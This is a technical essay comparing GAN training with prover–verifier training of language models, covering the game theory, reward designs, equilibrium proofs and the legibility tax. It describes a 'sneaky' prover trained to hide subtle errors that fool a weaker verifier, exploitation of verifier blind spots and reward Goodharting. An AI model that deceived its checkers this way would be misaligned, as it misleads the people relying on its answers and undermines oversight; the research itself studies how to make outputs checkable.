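# What GAN training teaches about training language-model provers against verifiers

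## GANs and prover–verifier training in outline

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that learn in competition. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates how likely each one is to be real. The discriminator learns from its mistakes, while the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator judges to be real. If training succeeds, the generated pictures are hard to tell from the real ones. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and likened the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

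Prover–verifier training gives two language models roughly the same roles. The prover writes solutions to problems. The verifier, usually a weaker model, scores how likely each solution is to be correct, and the prover earns a reward when the score is high. This is meant to teach the prover to write solutions that a weaker reader, and eventually a human, can check.

Goodfellow and colleagues listed several ways GAN training can fail, and a prover that learns from a verifier's score might fail in the same ways. It might also avoid some of these failures, because the two methods are more alike in outline than in detail.

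### The GAN game

The generator $G$ takes a vector of random noise $z$, drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and turns it into a sample $G(z)$. Different noise gives different samples, so the generator defines a whole distribution of outputs without anyone writing down a formula for it. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$, real or generated, and returns a number $D(x)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the real data. The two networks play for a single quantity:

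$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1, and the second when it gives generated samples a probability near 0. A perfect discriminator would raise $V$ to 0. One that gives every sample a probability of ½ gets $2\log\tfrac12$, or about −1.39. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise $V$ and the generator's to lower it. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later introduction to GANs, calls this version a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss.

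Training alternates between small updates to the discriminator and small updates to the generator. In a discriminator step, the program draws a batch of real samples and an equal number of noise vectors, runs the noise through the generator, and moves the discriminator's parameters in the direction that raises $V$. After $k$ such steps, it draws fresh noise and moves the generator's parameters once in the direction that lowers $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, which takes the least computation. They argued that training the discriminator to completion before each generator step would take a prohibitive amount of computation and, on a finite dataset, would make the discriminator overfit, so that it fit the peculiarities of its training examples and lost accuracy on new ones.

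They also changed the generator's objective in practice. Early in training, generated samples are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ goes nearly flat. If $D(G(z)) = 0.01$, the slope of that term with respect to the discriminator's raw output (its value before conversion to a probability) has a magnitude of only 0.01, so the generator learns almost nothing. If the generator instead maximises $\log D(G(z))$, the slope at the same point is 0.99.

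The program labels each sample by whether it came from the dataset or the generator, so the labels are certain and nobody has to add them by hand. The generator never receives a real sample and learns about the data only through the discriminator.

### From interactive proofs to neural provers

Prover–verifier training, unlike GAN training, derives from interactive proofs, which complexity theorists began to study in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak but trustworthy verifier that a statement is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the standard definition for yes-or-no questions, which has two parts. Completeness requires that when the true answer is yes, the verifier accepts the honest prover's argument with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_c$. Soundness requires that when the true answer is no,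 the verifier rejects with probability at least $1 - \epsilon_s$, whatever prover it faces. The two error probabilities must add up to less than 1. Completeness therefore needs only one good prover, while soundness must hold for every possible prover, which no finite set of trials can establish.

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) replaced both parties with neural networks. The prover reads an input $x$ and sends a message $z$, and the verifier reads both and gives a probability $p_v$ for each answer. The verifier's loss is $-\log p_v(y \mid x, z)$, where $y$ is the true answer. The prover always argues for yes, so its loss is $-\log p_v(1 \mid x, z)$, where 1 means yes. The two losses are the same when the true answer is yes, so the players cooperate on those inputs and compete on the rest.

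One of their test problems gives an example of what a learned proof can look like. Each image is a 10-by-10 grid containing a single plus sign, red or blue, and the verifier can inspect only part of it. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. If it is blue, the prover sends its location and the verifier confirms the claim. If it is red, the prover sends the location of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier inspects the patch and rejects the claim. The two networks trained by alternating gradient steps, much as in a GAN. On the simplest task, the verifier made five updates for each prover update.

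These were small networks on toy problems. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), prover–verifier games in machine learning are still mainly used to train models to produce checkable outputs.

### What Kirchner and colleagues ask of the two models

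They use grade-school math word problems, each with one numerical answer, from a public dataset that they enlarged with 100,000 synthetic problems. The prover receives a problem $x$ and writes a solution $z$, which contains its reasoning and a final answer. The verifier judges the solution, whereas in the work of Anil and colleagues it classified the problem. A conventional program compares the final answer with the known one and returns the ground-truth label, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x,z)$, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as correct.

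Completeness and soundness have to change to fit this task. For a prover $\pi$ and a verifier $v$ whose score runs from 0 to 1, Kirchner and colleagues define them as follows:

- Completeness: for every problem $x$, $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x, \pi(x)) = v(x, \pi(x)) = 1$. The prover is always right and the verifier always accepts.
- Soundness: for every prover $\pi'$ in the same class of models and every $x$, if $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$ then $v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0$. No prover of this class gets a wrong solution past the verifier.

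No neural network meets either condition, and in the experiments the team accepted an approximation, with a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and rarely accepts incorrect ones under the attacks they tried. Restricting soundness to one class of models weakens the guarantee, because even in theory it doesn't cover a stronger prover or a cleverer attack.

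Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to Kirchner's completeness condition because it requires the prover to solve every problem, which has little to do with whether its work is easy to check. If the prover gets a hard problem wrong and the verifier rightly rejects the solution, the condition fails even though the checking worked. Kim and Lee instead require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct.

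### One round of training

Both models come from the GPT-4 family and are first lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, reports that they differ by about three orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the computation used for a model's initial training.

Before the first round, Kirchner and colleagues randomly split the training problems into two equal halves, a step that GAN training does not have. The verifier trains on one half and the prover on the other, so the verifier always scores the prover on problems the verifier has not trained on.

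A round opens with the verifier. For each of its problems the program collects several solutions, half of them correct and half incorrect. In the opening round, numbered 0, the starting prover writes them all. Later, the provers of earlier rounds supply a share, so the pool includes the deceptive solutions that fooled earlier verifiers. The verifier gives each solution a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any real number, and learns by comparing a correct solution $z^+$ with an incorrect one $z^-$ to the same problem:

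$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z^+) - V(x,z^-)\big)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(x,z)^2\right]$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The first term is about 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points above the incorrect one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points below. Statisticians call this way of learning from pairs the Bradley–Terry model. Because the first term depends only on the difference between the scores, the verifier could add any constant to all its scores on a problem without changing that term. The second term, with its small weight $\lambda$, keeps the scores centred on zero. The team then freezes the verifier.

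Next comes the prover, a single model that plays one of two roles depending on its prompt. Both roles should convince the verifier, the helpful prover with a correct solution and the sneaky prover with an incorrect one. The sneaky prompt presents the task as a study aid for the user. In it, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out, and is warned of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The program assigns the roles at random with equal probability, and both roles share the same weights.

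The prover learns by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores instead of on examples of what to write. The prover writes a complete solution token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program then computes a single number for the whole text, the reward, and updates the prover so that the choices behind high-reward solutions become more probable and those behind low-reward solutions less probable. Because the reward applies to the whole solution, the prover needs many attempts to learn which lines earned it. Kirchner and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

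A prover that pursues reward alone can drift a long way from ordinary language. The usual brake is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The prover then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\left[R(z) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, here the prover's own starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. Averaged over the prover's outputs, the logarithm is the divergence. Kirchner and colleagues describe their coefficient as small and took it over from the default settings for ChatGPT. Kim and Lee, who reimplemented the procedure with open models, set $\beta$ to 0.001. At that value, a solution that the prover now writes ten times as often as the reference model would costs it about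 0.0023, while a solution one standard deviation above the average verifier score can earn a reward of 1. A brake that weak will not do much to stop a trick that pays.

In some experiments, the prover phase runs until the verifier scores the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. In others, it runs for a fixed 4,000 or 8,000 steps. Both models then return to their starting weights. Only the pool of solutions carries over to the next round, for the verifier to learn from. According to OpenAI, training as a whole ends when the sneaky prover can no longer find wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

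Kim and Lee kept this structure but changed several parts. Their prover is Llama-2-7b-chat and their verifier is the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, each trained on 8,000 problems. Kirchner and colleagues gave every earlier round an equal share of the verifier's data, but Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round, so the newest solutions dominate. Their main proposal also splits the prover into a solver, trained only to be right, and a translator, which rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check.

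### Three rewards for the prover

Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions of $R$, and the choice decides how closely their game resembles a GAN.

They call their preferred version signed relative convincingness (SRC). The program takes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, subtracts the batch's average score from each, and calls the result $V'$. Then

$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

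A solution fits the role if it is correct and the role is helpful, or incorrect and the role is sneaky. Correctness-gated convincingness (CGC) puts the label first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if the solution fits the role} \\ V_0 & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

with $V_0 = -2$, lower than practically all verifier scores. The third version is the verifier's score alone, $R = V$, with no roles. The team named this setup iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target.

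An invented batch of four solutions, whose scores average 0.5, makes the difference visible:

| Solution | Score $V$ | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 | −2 | 2.0 |
| B, incorrect | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C, correct | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.2 |
| D, incorrect | −1.2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

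SRC penalizes a helpful prover more for writing C, which is correct but unconvincing, than for writing B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. This violates an assumption in the team's theory, that a solution which fits the prover's role always earns more than one which does not. They did this deliberately, to put convincingness ahead of correctness, and report that it helped training converge. CGC satisfies the assumption. When the verifier's score is the whole reward, the ground-truth labels still train the verifier but no longer train the prover directly. Like a GAN's generator, the prover then learns only from the other network's output.

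### The two procedures side by side

| | GAN (Goodfellow and colleagues) | Prover–verifier training (Kirchner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Generating player | A network that turns noise into a sample | A language model that receives a problem and, under SRC and CGC, a role |
| Judging player | A discriminator that estimates whether a sample is real | A verifier, usually much smaller than the prover, that scores correctness |
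| The judge's training data | Equal batches of real and generated samples | Correct and incorrect solutions by the starting prover and earlier provers |
| Labels | Origin of the sample, known for free | Correctness of the final answer, from a known answer to every problem |
| What the generating player learns from | The gradient of the discriminator's output | One number per solution, which under SRC and CGC also depends on the label |
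| Alternation | One discriminator step, one generator step | A full training of the verifier, then up to thousands of prover steps against it |
| What carries over | The weights of both networks | Stored solutions only |

The difference in the alternation row is large in practice. A GAN's discriminator can adapt to a new trick at the next step, but a frozen verifier cannot adapt until the round ends, and by then the prover may have been using the trick for thousands of steps.

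The generator and discriminator in a GAN always have opposing objectives, whereas the helpful prover and the verifier have mostly aligned ones. Only the sneaky prover is rewarded for the verifier's errors, unless the verifier's score is the whole reward, in which case the helpful prover is rewarded for them too.

Researchers who study prover–verifier training have written little about its resemblance to GAN training. Anil and colleagues cite the GAN as an example of a game that aims at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. They also suspected that advances in GAN optimisation could help their own training, but left this to future work. Kirchner and colleagues cite no GAN papers. They relate their method to adversarial training, which makes a classifier robust by training it on inputs designed to fool it.

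The explicit comparison came from distillation, a neighbouring field that trains small models to imitate large ones. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a student model against a discriminator that learns to tell the student's answers from those of a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. They equate the generator with the model under reinforcement learning, the discriminator with the model that supplies rewards, and the discriminator's output with the reward. Their discriminator minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as Kirchner's verifier, but it compares teacher and student answers instead of correct and incorrect ones. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) continues this work and examines which student answers the discriminator should train on. Both methods are GANs for text in the strict sense, because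 the discriminator judges where an answer came from, not whether it is right.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines GAN training with prover–verifier training. A judging model reads a mathematical argument in slices of up to 320 tokens. It is rewarded for telling the reasoning model's slices from reference slices, which is the standard GAN objective, and, at half the weight, for verdicts that match whether the final answer is correct. The reasoning model receives one point for a correct answer plus the average verdict on its slices. Liu and colleagues warn that the two models may drift together, with the judge becoming too generous and the reasoning becoming plausible but shallow.

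### Four failures to look for

Training is unstable when the two players fail to settle. Each improves against an opponent that is also changing, so the pair can circle without getting better, or one player can grow so strong that the other stops learning. The 2014 convergence proof gives little assurance against this because, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains, it assumes that training can adjust the players' functions directly, whereas real training adjusts the parameters of deep networks. A prover and verifier that start afresh each round may be less prone to circling, but a verifier can still be too weak or too strong for its prover.

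Goodfellow and colleagues did not train their discriminator to completion because of the danger that it would overfit. A verifier, however, trains at length on a fixed set of problems, so it may memorise them or learn a feature that happens to accompany correct solutions, such as a style that only the helpful prover uses.

A generator can also exploit the discriminator's blind spots, regions where bad samples get high scores. The sneaky prover is there to find such blind spots in the verifier, and its successes become training data for the next round. It is an open question whether this training removes blind spots faster than the prover finds new ones.

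Finally, mode collapse is a loss of variety in which the generator maps many different noise vectors to the same output because that output fools the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and traced it to training the generator too long without updating the discriminator. In Kirchner's procedure, the prover trains for thousands of steps against a verifier that does not update, and one convincing style of solution would be enough to earn a high score.

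## What the discriminator and the verifier are trained to detect, and where each game settles

A discriminator learns to tell where a sample came from, while a verifier learns to tell whether a solution is correct. This difference matters most at the end of training. Suppose a generator writes arithmetic solutions that nobody can tell from a textbook's. A discriminator can then do no better than chance, but a verifier can still separate the right answers from the wrong ones. GAN training has therefore succeeded when the discriminator's output carries no information, whereas success in prover–verifier training means the verifier is always right.

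### The best possible discriminator

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the best discriminator against a fixed generator. Let $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ be the probability that the generator produces the sample $x$. If there are finitely many possible samples, the value of the game is

$$V(D,G) = \sum_x \Big[\, p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1 - D(x)) \,\Big]$$

For continuous data such as images, an integral replaces the sum. A discriminator with no limits on its capacity can choose its output at each $x$ freely, so maximising $V$ means maximising each bracket on its own. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

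$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}{1 - D(x)} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

Dividing $D^*$ by $1 - D^*$ gives the odds that $x$ is real. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the odds is

$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

These log-odds are the discriminator's raw output. They are positive where the generator produces $x$ too rarely, negative where it produces $x$ too often, and zero where it has the frequency right. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) calls the optimal discriminator a "local density-ratio object". Its output at $x$ depends only on how common $x$ is in each source.

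An example with only two possible outcomes, A and B, shows the formula at work:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in the data | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Frequency from the generator | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Optimal discriminator $D^*$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds | +1.39 | −1.39 |

The generator can lower $V$ by producing A more often. Once it produces A 80% of the time, $D^*$ is ½ for both outcomes and the log-odds are zero.

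Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that the idealised game can settle only here. When the discriminator is $D^*$, the value of the game is $-\log 4 + 2\,\text{JS}(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}})$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In the example, the divergence starts at 0.19, giving a game value of −1.00, and falls to zero when the generator matches the data, giving a value of −1.39.

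Now suppose the data is homework from a student who gets 80% of problems right, where A is a right answer and B is a wrong one. Against a generator that is always right, $D^*(\text{A})$ is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, and $D^*(\text{B})$ is 0.2/0.2, or 1. The discriminator rates a wrong answer as certain to be the student's, so it rewards the generator for making mistakes. A perfect verifier would score A at 1 and B at 0 however often the generator produced each, because correctness depends only on the problem and the solution.

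Real verifiers are too weak to determine every solution's label, so they rely on the features they can detect. The best score such a verifier can give is again a ratio, based on how common a feature is among correct solutions compared with incorrect ones, and it shifts when the prover's writing changes. The verifier can therefore learn to detect who wrote a solution instead of whether it is correct.

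### Who commits first

Training should ideally settle on a perfect verifier, but whether it does depends on the rules of the game. Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ only in the order of three events: the prover chooses its strategy, the verifier chooses its strategy, and the problem appears. For a neural network, choosing a strategy means fixing its weights.

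When both players choose at once, the game settles at a Nash equilibrium. When one commits first, it settles at a Stackelberg equilibrium. The player that commits first is the leader, and the other, the follower, gives its best response. The leader takes that response into account in advance. If the leader has weights $w_1$ and loss $L_1$, and the follower's best response is $w_2^*(w_1)$, the leader chooses

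$$w_1^* = \arg\min_{w_1} L_1\big(w_1, w_2^*(w_1)\big)$$

In the table, a protocol pairs a prover's way of presenting evidence with a verifier's way of checking it, and "reliable" means complete and sound.

| Order of events | Is every reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a reliable protocol? | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players together, then problem | Yes | No | Coordination problem |
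| Problem, then both players together | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | None |
| Problem, verifier, prover | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | No | Trivial verifier |

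Four of the versions fail because the verifier sees the problem before it commits to a rule. If the answer is yes, the verifier can adopt the rule "always answer yes" and reach zero loss without learning anything about checking. Kirchner's procedure guards against a similar failure by splitting the training problems, so that the verifier's weights are fixed before it sees any of the problems on which it will score the prover.

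In the flood-the-zone failure, the prover commits to a strategy first and minimizes its loss by sending an uninformative message. Anil and colleagues prove this with a small example. The input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the right answer is "no" for 0 and "yes" for 1, and the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover's loss is the negative log of the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whatever the input. The prover can either report the input or send the same blank message every time. If it commits to reporting the input, the verifier's best response is to give "yes" zero probability when the input is 0, so the prover's loss on those inputs is $-\log 0$, which is infinite. If it commits to the blank message, the verifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of ½, so the prover's loss is only $-\log\tfrac12$, or one bit.

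The GAN formula has the same order. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that the minimisation over $G$ is the outer loop and the maximisation over $D$ is the inner one. In effect, the generator commits first and the discriminator responds with $D^*$. The generator's best choice also makes the discriminator output ½ everywhere. This is the aim in a GAN, because the generator can achieve it only by reproducing the data distribution, whereas a prover can leave the verifier at ½ by withholding evidence.

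Letting the prover lead can still work under other rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deliberately does this in a debate between a prover and a second model, the estimator. Its soundness proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a fixed prover.

The coordination problem arises when both players choose at the same time. A reliable protocol is then always a Nash equilibrium, since the verifier makes no errors and no other message would help the prover. But there are also bad equilibria, such as one where the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends noise. Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would only be reading noise and any evidence from the prover would go unread, so both would have to change together to escape.

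A verifier that commits to its strategy first can leave a bad equilibrium without the prover having to change first. In the plus-sign task, if the verifier commits to inspecting whatever patch the prover points to, the prover's best response is to point to the blue plus whenever there is one. The general proof works the same way. Anil and colleagues assume that at least one available verifier is reliable, and committing to it brings the verifier's loss to zero. Any unreliable verifier has a loss above zero, because on some input either no prover can convince it of a true yes or some prover can convince it of a false one. The best commitment is therefore always to a reliable verifier, whether the prover chooses its strategy before or after it sees the problem.

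Solving for this equilibrium directly takes a lot of computation, because the leader's gradient has to account for the follower's whole response. Anil and colleagues instead trained towards a Nash equilibrium, then tested whether the verifier would also do well as the leader. They froze it and searched for messages that would fool it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising each message directly. On the plus-sign task, the verifier's precision, the share of its yes answers that were right, was 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. A verifier trained alongside a fully cooperative prover scored 0 on both tests. These figures come from the best of four runs, at the point in training where the verifier did best, and its performance fluctuated throughout. Whether larger models reach such an equilibrium at all depends on how stable training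 is.

In Anil's analysis, the prover's message is a fixed function of the input, and the verifier can only mix fixed yes-or-no rules. Hammond and Adam-Day found that the match between equilibria and reliable protocols depends on this restriction. They give a decision problem that has a valid protocol, but where, without the restriction, being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a protocol to be valid.

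They also distinguish two losses a verifier might minimise. The expected loss is its error rate over the whole distribution of problems, and the worst-case loss is its error rate on the problem where it does worst. A verifier that always errs on one problem in a hundred and never on the others has an expected loss of 0.01 and a worst-case loss of 1. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss, although soundness concerns the worst-case loss.

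Some methods hold soundness to a stricter standard than completeness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of Self-Proving Models, a 2025 method that requires soundness against every prover but measures completeness, the model's success at convincing the verifier, as an average. Its verifier is a fixed procedure that people specified by hand, which is easier to prove things about than a neural network.

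### Kirchner's theorem and what it assumes

Kirchner and colleagues extended the verifier-first result to written solutions. They write the prover's reward as $r(v, q)$, where $v$ is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and $q$ is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it does not. The theorem requires that

- any solution that fits the role earns more than any that does not, and among those that fit, a higher score earns more;
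- the verifier's loss is lowest exactly when its score equals the ground-truth label;
- the provers can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions;
- every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution.

By Theorem 1, a verifier $v^*$ and a helpful prover $h^*$ are complete and sound if and only if they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky prover $s^*$.

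To prove the first direction, suppose that $v^*$ and $h^*$ are complete and sound. The helpful prover earns the maximum, $r(1,1)$. The sneaky prover writes some wrong solution and earns $r(0,1)$. Every other wrong solution also scores 0, and a correct one would not fit its role, so the sneaky prover can't do better. The verifier's loss is zero, so no player gains by changing its strategy.

For the converse, suppose the players are at an equilibrium. A verifier that labelled every solution correctly would have zero loss, so the verifier, as leader, must also have zero loss at the equilibrium. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it would gain by switching to a correct solution, whatever the verifier's scores. If its solution were correct but scored below 1, the verifier's loss would be above zero. If any wrong solution to any problem scored above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by writing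 it. None of these cases can occur at an equilibrium, so $v^*$ and $h^*$ are complete and sound.

Real models depart furthest from the theory in its assumption about the sneaky prover, which the proof requires to find every wrong solution the verifier would accept. A language model samples only a fraction of the possible functions, and its training finds better responses but seldom the best one. If the sneaky prover misses an error that the verifier would accept, both models can stop improving while the verifier is still unsound. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and aim only for an approximate, local equilibrium. Their verifier also isn't a leader in the full sense. It commits first in each round, but it learns from the provers of past rounds, whereas the leader in the theorem anticipates the next prover's response.

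The proof also assumes that the verifier could be a perfect judge of solutions. Such a verifier could solve each problem itself and compare final answers without reading the argument, and the pair would still be complete and sound. The theorem therefore guarantees correct verdicts but not readable solutions. If training makes solutions easier to follow, it must be because the verifier is too weak to judge them without the argument, and the theorem does not model that weakness. Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of a prover–verifier game does include it, by requiring that the verifier cannot solve the problem alone.

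A weak verifier may also be unable to check the argument. *Trust but Verify* (2026) ran a prover–verifier exchange between language models without training them for it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, the accuracy gap between answers the verifier accepted and those it rejected nearly disappeared, and its verdicts were close to chance. This resembles a GAN discriminator that outputs ½, but the cause was the verifier's lack of knowledge.

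### The legibility tax

Even when the training works, a prover trained to be both correct and easy to check is less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover for correct final answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, judged them more slowly and less accurately than the starting model's solutions. The helpful prover from the full game was about as legible to the contractors as the starting model and substantially more accurate, but less accurate than the prover trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax, and Kim and Lee report it as 60% accuracy compared with 80%.

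Part of the legibility tax may come from the training setup. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, which Kirchner and colleagues tentatively attribute to the weights it shares with the sneaky prover. The prover also has to do its thinking in the same text that the verifier reads, so it can't work roughly first and then write a clean version. The team suggested using a second model to write up the solution, and Kim and Lee built one.

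In the decoupled game, the solver stays fixed while the translator learns to rewrite its solutions. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. In its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong answer, and it receives the true answer so that it can avoid it without solving the problem. The verifier learns from ground-truth labels as before.

Kim and Lee prove a counterpart to Kirchner's theorem. The players are at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful, the verifier accepts its translation whenever the answer is correct, and the verifier accepts no wrong solution. The proof needs an extra case for problems that the solver gets wrong, because even a faithful translator then argues for a false answer, and a sound verifier scores it at 0.

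On 1,024 test problems, Kim and Lee measured these accuracies for their 7-billion-parameter models:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator's 56.9% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and its reward requires it to keep that answer. It did so on 99.8% of test problems, so its accuracy could hardly have differed from the solver's. In the ordinary game, which scored low, the prover wrote the proof without any separate reasoning beforehand. Kim and Lee say that this could have been another main reason for the tax.

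It is harder to tell whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds of the decoupled game and published training curves for the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, a sign that the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people.

One of their sample problems gives some reason for doubt. A librarian lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. The faithful translator's solution from round 8 states the 42, computes 3 × 42 = 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. Both solutions are short and clear, and they differ only in the final answer, so the reader has to do the missing addition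 to tell which is correct.

### When the ground-truth labels run out

All of these games need a known answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less relevant where such answers are too hard or expensive to collect. They suggest that the verifier might then rely on how convincing a solution is, or on consistency among several solutions to the same problem. Either can favour a wrong answer. For example, if a prover reaches the same wrong answer in 60% of its attempts, a majority vote labels that answer correct, and a verifier trained on the vote learns to recognise what the prover usually writes.

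Expert answers can also substitute for a verifier, and using them brings back the GAN's discriminator. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) describes a group of recent methods in which a discriminator replaces the verifier entirely. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents one of them, RARO, which is designed for tasks such as poetry that have no objective test of quality. A single language model writes answers and also acts as a critic, and the critic earns a reward for telling those answers from an expert's.

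In Cai and colleagues' first design, the critic read one answer at a time and labelled it as the expert's or the model's. As the model approached the expert, the critic was reduced to guessing, as Goodfellow's formula predicts. Its random verdicts became random rewards, and training grew unstable. The researchers then showed the critic an expert answer and a model answer side by side and let it declare a tie, which gives the critic and the model each a set reward. A critic that can't tell the two answers apart gets ½ on average by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie if its reward for one is above ½. This removes the noise, but once every comparison is a tie, all the model's answers get the same reward, which no longer steers the model towards better ones.

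The method can achieve strong results before that point. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four integers to make 24, it nearly matched training with a program that checks every answer. On a broader set of mathematics problems, it was 8.2% more accurate than the strongest alternative that used no such program.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) labels its critic's training examples partly by origin and partly by answer. The expert's solutions are positive, and copies of them with inserted errors are negative. The model's own solutions are positive if they reach the expert's answer and negative otherwise, so the critic can't separate the two groups by origin alone. If the expert is right and the problem has only one answer, agreement with the expert is equivalent to Kirchner's ground-truth label, but if the expert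 is wrong, the critic learns the mistake.

With source labels alone, the expert's accuracy also limits the model's. In theory, if the expert is right 80% of the time, the game settles when the model is too, as with the generator in the homework example. An ideal discriminator would treat any further improvement as evidence that the expert did not write the answer.

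## How the judgement reaches the generator: gradients for images, rewards for text

An accurate discriminator or verifier can still give the network it trains very little to learn from. An image generator receives the judgement as a gradient with a value for every pixel, while a prover receives a single number for a whole solution. Both signals can vanish, but for different reasons, and the best-known GAN remedy works only for gradients.

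### A slope for every pixel

A colour picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high is a list of 12,288 numbers. The discriminator is a smooth function of those numbers, so a program can compute how much its output would change if any one of them rose slightly. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing such slopes, then carries them back to the generator's weights. For a generator with weights $\theta$ and a picture $x = G_\theta(z)$, the chain rule gives

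$$\nabla_\theta D(G_\theta(z)) = J^\top \nabla_x D(x)$$

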